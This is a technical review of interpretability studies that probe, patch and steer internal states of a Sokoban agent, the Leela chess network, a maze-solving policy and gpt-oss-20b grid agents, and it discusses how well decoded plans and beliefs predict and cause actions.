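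| Edited plan | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. There are only two sensible ways to solve these levels, so anything that steers the agent away from the short route may send it along the long one. The random results for the agent's route also had standard deviations of more than 30 points, so some random vectors diverted the agent often and others hardly at all. The probe's vectors did far better than the random ones in most cases. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the probe's vectors led by about 25 points.

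After an edit, the decoded plan usually showed the long route. This result is partly trivial, because the researchers had written some of the arrows into the network. But they had edited only the first square of the long route, so the network must have filled in the rest.

A weak edit changed little, and a very strong one disrupted the agent. Editing up to three squares of the long route helped when the edit was weak but did harm when it was strong. Leaving out the "never" vectors on the short route lowered the success rate, much more for agent routes than for box routes. The success with agent routes therefore came more from steering the agent away from the short route than from steering it towards the long one.

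A further experiment is harder to explain as general disruption, because the edits made the agent play better. The team built 200 levels with a corridor that a greedy push would block. When it had to move without waiting first, the agent solved none of them. Adding a single arrow, either for the agent to step into the corridor or for the box to move out of the way, enabled it to solve levels without waiting. In the second layer, the agent's arrow was highly effective, while the box's arrow did no better than a random vector. In the third, the box's arrow worked much better than the agent's. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two plans in or just after the second layer, though they did not test this separately.

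### Changing single moves on hard levels

Levels with two clear routes are convenient, but the agent spends most of its time in more complicated positions. Taufeeque and colleagues ran their tests on a standard set of hard levels. At a given step, they edited the plan at the square where the agent or the box was and checked whether the next move changed to match. They calculated the average effect from about 24,000 data points.

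Adding a probe's weight vector p to the activations h raises the probe's reading by a fixed amount,

(h + p)·p = h·p + ‖p‖²,

whatever the reading was before. This may be too little if the network strongly favours another direction. They therefore used the edit described earlier, which raises the reading to a chosen level α and no further. If the reading is 4 and α is 10, for example, the edit adds 6. They also set the readings for all the other directions, and for "no visit", to zero. They report that they needed this more precise edit to see causal effects on the hard levels.

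Besides the two direction probes, they tested one that marks the box the agent will move next and one that marks the target it will fill next.

| Probe | F1 | Level α | Average causal effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

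They searched for the best α for each probe, so an unlucky choice of strength does not explain the low figures. The box-direction probe is the best predictor and by far the most effective for steering. It correctly predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. Among the other three, accuracy is a poor guide to causal effect. For example, the next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe but steers slightly worse.

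The best-case column accounts for cases where the agent seemed to resist an edit that would push a box against a wall, when the box would later have to move away from that wall. The researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

Three attempts would raise the score even if deadlocks had nothing to do with the failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability c, at least one succeeds with probability

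1 − (1 − c)³.

For c = 7.1% this gives 19.8%, close to the measured 20.7%. For the next-box and next-target probes it gives 15.6% and 13.2%, against measured values of 15.1% and 13.2%. For box directions it gives 87%, slightly more than the measured 82.5%. The best-case scores alone are not evidence that the agent avoids deadlocks, though it may well do so. These scores are also comparable only with other scores that allow several attempts.

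### Why the results for the agent's route differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handcrafted, with two routes | Standard hard levels |
| Squares edited | The short route and the start of the long one | The agent's current square |
| Duration | Repeated throughout the level | Tested one step at a time |
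| Edit | Adds the probe's vector | Raises one reading to α, sets the others to zero |
| Success | Solves the level by the long route | Makes the intended next move |

The form of the edit is unlikely to explain the gap. Taufeeque and colleagues used the more forceful method and got the weaker result.

The choice of levels probably matters, since the same team could steer their own network on simple levels by writing a route for the agent into it. In one such level, a box stands next to its target and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. Without intervention, the agent went right for three steps, then turned back and went left. When the researchers wrote the arrows for one path into the network at the first step, the agent followed that path. This result also makes it unlikely that the network's longer training or a general defect in the probe explains the gap.

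However, they edited the arrows along a path in this level and only one square in the hard levels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the level from the effect of editing more squares. They suspect that editing a single square leaves contradictory information at the other squares, which could make the network malfunction. Bush and colleagues' results on handcrafted levels offer some support, because success fell sharply when that team stopped editing the short route. Neither team tested this directly by varying the number of squares edited on hard levels.

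Keeping the agent on a bad route usually requires repeated edits. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. In one nearly empty level, it followed a roundabout route for a box during the four steps in which they edited the plan, then took a shorter route from the fifth. This cannot by itself explain a low score for the very next move. Repeated edits ahead of the agent may have more time to spread through the network, but neither study tested that separately.

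The probes also predict different things. Bush and colleagues' agent probe predicts the agent's step onto a square, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues describe theirs as predicting the direction the agent takes from a square, although they call the two concepts the same. Bush and colleagues had tried both versions and found that single-square probes predict the step off a square moderately less well. They did not report using that version to steer the agent.

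Finally, the agent's route may matter less when there is a plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from their simple levels that the network prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. Both results could then be right, because walking to the boxes is the main choice in the levels where the agent's route had a strong effect.

### Channels that carry the plan

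A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), made it possible to examine this account without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, 32 in each layer. Each channel stores one number for each square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board. They found that many channels stand for movement in one direction. If such a channel is strongly active at a square, a box there will move in that direction. They use the term "path channels" for the channels that hold box routes, agent routes or mixtures of directions.

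| Channels | Number | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Targets, boxes and the agent | 8 | |
| No clear meaning | 21 | |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the remaining 37 channels mostly hold short-term information. The researchers tested this division by ablation. At each step, they set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation and the rest of its memory. This removes what the channel remembers but keeps what the network can work out afresh. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, and ablating the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the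 researchers also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The ablation shows that the network depends on the memory in its path channels, but not that the other 37 channels are unimportant. Those 37 include the eight next-action channels, which the network can refill at every step, so removing their memory may have little effect. When the researchers set the next-action channels to a different action, the agent nearly always took it.

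The team calculated the intervention scores by editing channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments of play and counting a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action. This makes the scores roughly comparable with the best-case scores of the earlier probes, which were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, although the probes' scores came from hard levels and the channel study used mostly medium ones. The channels were more than twice as effective as the probe for the agent's route but hardly better for boxes, where the margins of error overlap.

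### How the network extends and revises a plan

After identifying the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how the network builds a plan. Connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Where two directions compete at a square, their channels suppress each other until only one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the competing channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

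Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and weaken it, so that another path can take over. The team tested this at moments when part of a plan had just lost more than half of its strength next to a square with a negative value. They made that value positive and checked whether the plan still weakened. The plan kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for moves within about ten steps.

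The network appears to prefer short routes only because they usually connect first. The researchers gave it a starting state with two partly finished routes, 7 and 13 squares long, each lacking two squares, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares, it chose the shorter one.

They also used these findings to improve the agent. The original network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, and on larger boards its plans faded before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. This improvement, like the result of the corridor experiment, is hard to attribute to general disruption.

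It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues think that the network searches from both ends and evaluates the paths it finds. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a separate value for each candidate plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose between complete plans by comparing such values. The later work found that the strength of a path acts somewhat like a value, though it does not reflect the path's length. The network can act on a plan whichever of these accounts is right.

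Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, developed similar channels and connections. However, the intervention scores come from a single network, and other designs or games may lead to different solutions.

### What a weak effect can mean

The path channels suggest that the network uses the agent's planned route, and that there are two other reasons why edits using the agent-direction probe changed the agent's move only 7.1% of the time. Because the probe reached an F1 of 72.3% but the edits had so little effect, this had looked like a clear example of a state that predicts behaviour without much influencing it.

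Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes gave weight to the path channels and also to channels that merely vary with them, so editing along a probe's direction changes both. This resembles what Emneby and colleagues found with unpenalised probes, but these probes had a penalty on their weights, whose size the researchers had chosen by how well the probes predicted, not by how well they steered. Their general conclusion that probes find a predictive rather than a causal representation is too strong for the box probe, which steered almost as well as the channels.

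The other cause is timing. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the score of 53.2% includes the moments when it is. Suppose that the agent pushes a box in a fraction q of the tested moments and that the edit never works then. If it works at a rate e in the other moments, the average is

(1 − q) · e.

If q were 40%, an average of 53.2% would mean a success rate of about 89% while the agent is walking freely. The researchers did not report a score for those moments alone, so this explanation is untested.

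Timing can't explain the whole difference between the probe and the channels. With q at 40%, the probe's best-case score of 20.7% would correspond to about 35% in the moments that count. The channels' score limits q to 46.8%, because e can't exceed 100%. At that limit, the probe would still reach only 39%. If pushing is about as common in both sets of levels, most of the gap must come from something else, such as the direction of the edit.

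The wiring of the network gives a reason why timing should matter. When a box is to move down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and step down. One of the agent channels does in fact copy the corresponding box channel, shifted up by one square. The box channels also contribute directly to some of the channels that select the next action. While the agent is pushing, the plan for the box therefore reaches the action by two routes:

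agent's route ← box's route → next action, and agent's route → next action.

When the agent is pushing a box, its planned direction will match its action almost perfectly but may have little effect on it. Editing the agent's planned route leaves the box's planned route in place, which can still produce the original move. When the agent is walking to a box, no push competes with its planned direction, and the channels that encode this direction can determine where it goes.

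An average over all moments hides this, because a score of 50% could come from a state that has a moderate influence all the time or from one that controls the action half the time and has no effect otherwise. The 48.9% for short-term plans may also be such a mixture. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative values in those channels also help to choose between competing routes and to avoid deadlocks, so many of the moments they tested may not have involved an obstacle. They expect that leaving those moments out would raise the score, but they have not reported the result.

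## Look-ahead in chess networks and goals in maze networks

A state can also influence an agent's actions even if it often doesn't match them. This happens when the rest of the network pushes more strongly towards a different action. In the chess network Leela, a calculation of future moves affects the choice of the next move even in positions where Leela plays a different move from the one the calculation supports. Similarly, in a maze-solving network, the influence of the cheese's position competes with a tendency to go to the top-right corner.

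### A chess network with activations for every square

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The studies described here examine only the network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Even without search, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps a set for each word, and attention heads copy information from one square to another. It scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore guessed, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves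 involve.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies positions in which Leela was likely to calculate ahead. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and an annotated best line for both players. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The paper tests whether Leela already takes the rook move into account when choosing the knight move.

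This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, compared with 47% of the original ones. The results below were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ.

### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted version of each position by a small change, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the difference would matter mainly to whatever Leela does beyond simple heuristics. They then patched the activations of one square in one layer from the corrupted position into the original one, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

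log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that Leela gives it.

As expected, the square with the altered piece matters most in early layers, and the landing square of the first move matters most in late layers. But in the middle layers, the landing square of the follow-up becomes important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among all the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

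One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers took the heads that matched the piece making the follow-up move and blocked the information leaving the square where that piece lands. In puzzles with longer lines, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. Leela apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece could do after it arrives.

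Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square. Let t be the landing square of the first move and h_y the activations at square y. Apart from a constant, the probe gives each square the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t),

where U and V are matrices fitted to the data, and predicts the square with the highest score. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time.

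Training therefore made the follow-up move easy to read from the activations. But in these puzzles the position largely determines both moves and could be their common cause. The evidence that Leela uses the information therefore comes from the experiments with patching and blocked attention weights.

Patching a square replaces everything the network stores there, which may include facts such as which pieces attack the square, so an effect does not show that the relevant content is a future move. The probe partly makes up for this by showing that the future move is at least available to the network. Jenner and colleagues did not write a different follow-up into the network and check whether Leela's first move changed to suit it, as researchers did with planned routes in Sokoban. Their experiments therefore establish that Leela's choice of the correct move depends on what it stores on these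 squares, but they are weaker evidence that it stores a plan there.

### How far ahead Leela looks

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move, counting both players' moves, affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, because a probe could recover it from Leela only slightly better than from a random network.

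The effect is strongest for a move that Leela makes elsewhere after the opponent has captured the piece Leela just moved, and weakest when Leela captures on the square the opponent has just moved to. The pattern looked similar at the third, fifth and seventh moves, so Cruz suggests that the network reuses the same mechanisms at different distances ahead. The layer-12 head described above mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines.

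Probes could also read the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching a landing square used only by the opponent had no clear effect in any type of puzzle. The information may still affect Leela's choice of move indirectly, in ways that patching one square would miss.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is better evidence of what the state represents than a drop in performance, because spoiling one line should raise the probability of the other. It also suggests that Leela evaluates more than one line.

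### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

Because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles Leela solved, their study could not show what happens when the calculation and the chosen move disagree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases by reading the move Leela would choose after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the normalisation steps, and let the output part of the network compute move probabilities as usual.

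The correct move often ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. In one puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice had 88% probability after layer 10 and 61% after the next-to-last layer, but only 12% at the end, behind two safer rook moves. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required that Leela find the rest of the winning line when given the correct moves up to that point.

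| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probe accuracy for the follow-up | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the correct move, next-to-last layer | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 80% | 16% |

The last row differs partly by construction, since the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was correct.

With so many intermediate answers, the correct move could come first in one of them by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the network was looking ahead. Patching the follow-up move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching this square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to a random square. This held for 85.9%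 of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

A stricter test is whether look-ahead was necessary for the intermediate solution. The researchers ran it on the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still first in the next-to-last layer. Setting the single layer-12 attention weight to zero displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other paths. Look-ahead still works in many forgotten puzzles, but in some of the others a simpler heuristic may have found the move.

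### A learned preference for safe moves

The moves that Leela forgets have something in common. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela prefers a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors, tendencies that are right on average in the positions Leela trained on but wrong in these. To measure them, they borrowed formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish that score properties such as king safety and threats. If c is one of these scores and π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference for c is

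Σₘ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)].

Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network to give less priority to the opponent's threats, using the average gradient of this preference as the steering direction. Steering at the next-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, well above the result for random directions.

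These results do not show that caution caused 71.7% of the failures. The correct first move in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes Leela more aggressive will solve some of them. The same steering also solved about a third of the general-set puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, and these had no earlier solution to restore.

Two further checks support the explanation. Three of the four safety-related scores worked better as steering directions than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. When the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, the correct move gained little until the final layer, where about three quarters of its gain came and where most of the overriding takes place. The researchers have not identified the exact components responsible.

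The training objective does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. Leela's network learns to match how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it made 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. Removing the final layer would also make the network weaker overall. In matches between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated about 600 points above the version that stopped one layer earlier.

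### Why agreement misses the calculation

The researchers selected the forgotten puzzles so that Leela's move never matches the solution. The patching results still indicate that Leela can find the winning move in these puzzles and that this calculation affects its choice. Someone who judged whether Leela uses the calculation by checking its moves against the solutions would miss both facts.

Even an intervention can mislead a researcher who records only which move Leela plays. In one forgotten puzzle with a checkmate in two, setting the single attention weight in layer 12 to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela would not have played the correct move in either case.

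A simple model makes the problem clear. Suppose there are two candidate moves, and the log odds of the correct one are

c + r,

where c is the contribution of the calculation and r that of everything else. Suppose also that the calculation always contributes 2.

| Everything else, r | Probability with the calculation | Probability without it | Does the preferred move change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5% | 1% | No |
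| −1 | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| +3 | 99% | 95% | No |

The calculation shifts the log odds by the same amount in every row, but removing it changes the preferred move only when the other considerations are fairly evenly balanced. When r = −5, the calculation disagrees with the chosen move but still shifts the log odds. When r = +3, it agrees with the chosen move, but the network would have preferred that move without it. Whether the calculation agrees with the chosen move therefore depends as much on r as on the calculation.

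### Cheese against the corner

The competing influence is easier to see in the network that *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined. Other researchers had trained it with the cheese always in the top-right part of the maze, so heading for that corner worked nearly as well as heading for the cheese. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

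In the paper's roughly 5,200 mazes with a decision square, a fork where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the fork, and close to the fork in a straight line. An ideal maze-solver would consider only the steps and ignore straight-line distance, so the agent may be drawn to cheese that merely looks close. The paper reports the effect of steps with more confidence than the effect of straight-line distance.

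About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The researchers inspected the maps and found 11 that mark the position of the cheese. Across 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. The 40% figure understates how well the replacement conveys a new position, since the first step towards the new position may be the same as the first step towards the old one.

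The researchers could also redirect the agent by hand. They set a single activation in one of the 11 channels, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated

(π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t)

for each target square, where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities of the t correct steps on the shortest path. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a single wrong step 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

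The agent's tendency to go to the top right corner limited the effect of the edits, which worked less well the further the target was from the route to that corner. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway.

They also tested the two goals by steering. They calculated a cheese vector from the agent's starting square,

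v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese).

At that square, subtracting v from the activations gives exactly h(without cheese), which is the same as patching in the activations from the same maze with the cheese removed. At other squares, it only approximates this. Subtracting v made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner did the opposite: adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. As with noising and denoising, testing in only one direction could have missed the effect.

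### Influence and determination

A state influences an action if it has a causal effect on it in at least some situations. It determines the action if fixing its value also fixes the action, whatever the rest of the network contains. Writing z for the state and r for the rest, the difference is between

a = g(z, r) and a = g(z).

If every path to the action runs through a layer, that layer determines the next action in this sense. The cheese channels and Leela's calculation only influence it, because the maze network's attraction to the corner or Leela's preference for safe moves can still outweigh them.

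The share of edits that change an action does not measure the strength of the influence. In the two-move model, an edit that adds d to the log odds of a move makes that move preferred only if its log odds were between −d and 0. A success rate of 40% could therefore come from a weak influence tested in evenly balanced situations, or from a strong influence tested where other considerations are also strong. Reporting the change in log odds alongside the number of changed actions helps distinguish these cases.

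A strong edit may also overcome competing influences that the state's ordinary values would not. The maze researchers, for example, tuned the value of +5.5 to redirect the agent. The success of such an edit shows that the state can influence the action, but not how often it determines the action in ordinary operation. A better test would use values that the state takes in normal runs, in situations where the rest of the network favours a different action, such as when the cheese is far from the corner or the winning chess move is a sacrifice.

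## Beliefs and actions in language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by reading a description of its situation, such as a maze drawn in text or the history of a card game, and writing its next move. When it chooses badly, it may have misread the situation or failed to act on what it read. To tell these failures apart, researchers try to decode the agent's "beliefs", meaning information about the task that a probe can recover from the model's activations when the model chooses an action.

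Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, define a belief more exactly as the estimate of a hidden quantity that a linear probe reads from the activations feeding into the choice. They judge beliefs by accuracy, which they can do because researchers know the true value of every hidden quantity in a game. They stress that their definition does not assume the model uses the estimate.

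These beliefs are about the world, whereas the Sokoban probes predicted the agent's own moves. To compare a belief with behaviour, researchers therefore first have to work out which action would be best if the belief were true, and that depends on what they take the agent's goal to be.

### Moves that fit a decoded map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model received a complete grid as text, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a small neural network predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right for around 70% of squares. On the grids where the network did best, a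 linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The network's decoded maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal.

To compare the maps with behaviour, the researchers kept only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, then calculated the shortest routes. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's actions are "broadly consistent" with its internal representations, and that many of its mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

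The first figure is weak evidence that the model uses the map, because the real grid is a common cause of the map and the move, and the same moves are usually optimal on both grids. The real grid fits the moves slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% averaged over the five grid sizes. The researchers suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred map to single squares. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates can also make more moves count as optimal.

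The mistakes are more informative because the two grids disagree about the move in those cases, but some mistakes will fit the decoded map by chance. Suppose the goal is straight to the right across open floor, so that only "right" is optimal, and the probe places the goal one row too high. Then "up" is also optimal on the decoded map, and a random wrong move has a one-in-three chance of fitting it. The 57.9% supports the map only as far as it exceeds the rate expected by chance. The figure ranged from 88.4% in grids with few walls, where several moves are often equally good, to 37.4% in the most maze-like grids.

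The comparison also assumes that reaching the goal square is the agent's only goal. In another set of grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who assumed the wrong goal could blame such a detour on a faulty belief.

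They also decoded plans by training a probe to predict the next ten moves at once. The probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, though the best score for five moves was only 7.3%. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction. The 66.5% is surprisingly low, given that the reasoning has practically settled the next move by then. The probe evidently misses information that the model goes on to use.

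Finally, Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary patching experiments, in which they copied in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal elsewhere. Patching a single layer at the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they patched all layers together, either at the text of the grid or at the last word before the move. But patching all layers at the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and patching them all at the last word is almost the same as copying the other answer. Neither result shows that the decoded map guides the model, and they describe the causal link as an open challenge.

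### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how much an agent loses by not acting on its decoded belief. They also used gpt-oss-20b, in a nine-by-nine grid where the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door. Their data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions. At each decision, separate probes estimate the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Multiplying these estimates and rescaling the products over the possible situations gives the belief b(s), a probability for each situation s.

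The researchers do not assume that reaching the goal is all that matters to the agent. They infer a value g for every situation from the moves the model made. If T(s, a) is the situation that follows when the agent takes action a in situation s, they choose the values that make the formula

P(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σₐ′ exp(g(T(s, a′)))

fit those moves as well as possible. The expected value of an action under the belief is then

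Q(a) = Σₛ b(s) · g(T(s, a)),

and the belief-action gap is the difference between the best available action and the one taken:

R = maxₐ′ Q(a′) − Q(a).

For example, the agent might be in either of two squares. Moving up is worth 5 in the first square and 1 in the second. Moving right is worth 2 in the first and 4 in the second, and the other two moves are worse in both squares. The agent moves right.

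| Belief (first / second square) | Q(up) | Q(right) | Gap R | Value of knowing the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 60% / 40% | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With the sharper belief, moving up is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 and moving right is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, so the gap is 2.4. The last column shows how much the agent would gain by learning its square before choosing. An agent that knew its square would move up in the first and right in the second, for an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9, which is 0.3 more than always moving up.

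Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice. They first forced the model to answer straight from the prompt, then let it reason and took its normal answer.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Position decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

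(The last two rows cover situations that the probes had not seen in training.)

After reasoning, the model's moves fit the decoded belief better even though the belief is less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come from a sharper estimate of the agent's situation. This is true of the decoded estimate, but the smaller gap need not mean that the model uses its belief better. In the two-square example, the move and the values stay the same, and the gap falls from 2.4 to 0.6 only because the belief is more spread out. The value of knowing the square also rises, as it did in the experiment. Restricting the comparison to the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct does not remove this problem, because the belief became more spread out there too.

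Part of the fall could also come from the inferred values, because the gap tends to be smaller when the values explain the agent's moves better. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after reasoning. In new situations, the first set predicted 29.2% of moves, hardly more than the 25% expected from guessing, and the second predicted 45.2%. The researchers caution against comparing the two percentages directly, because the moves made without reasoning were much less evenly spread over the four directions.

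The activations seem to contain the information the agent would need to choose well. In a separate experiment with four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted 45.4% of the agent's own moves. When the researchers trained it on optimal moves instead, it predicted 96.0% of those.

Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly. In three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. But it answered in a separate run, so it may not have worked this out when it chose the move. The researchers then tracked six answers, about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door, while the model reasoned. The preferred move changed 682 times, and any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. Corrections of such simple facts therefore explain few of the changes in the preferred move, though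 the model may have reassessed the route.

### Editing the reasoning and the activations

Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to pick a move, to find out what influences the choice. The average probability it gave to the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 by the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through.

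They then combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. In 396 such pairs, the move from the reasoning's original decision received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, while the move from the prompt's original decision received 0.13 to 0.17. The written reasoning therefore strongly influences the choice, but this doesn't identify a particular belief as the cause, because the transplanted text can contain a description of the other situation as well as arguments for a move.

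The researchers could also redirect the model by adding one sentence saying that its current second choice was the correct move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. When the probability was above 0.95, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

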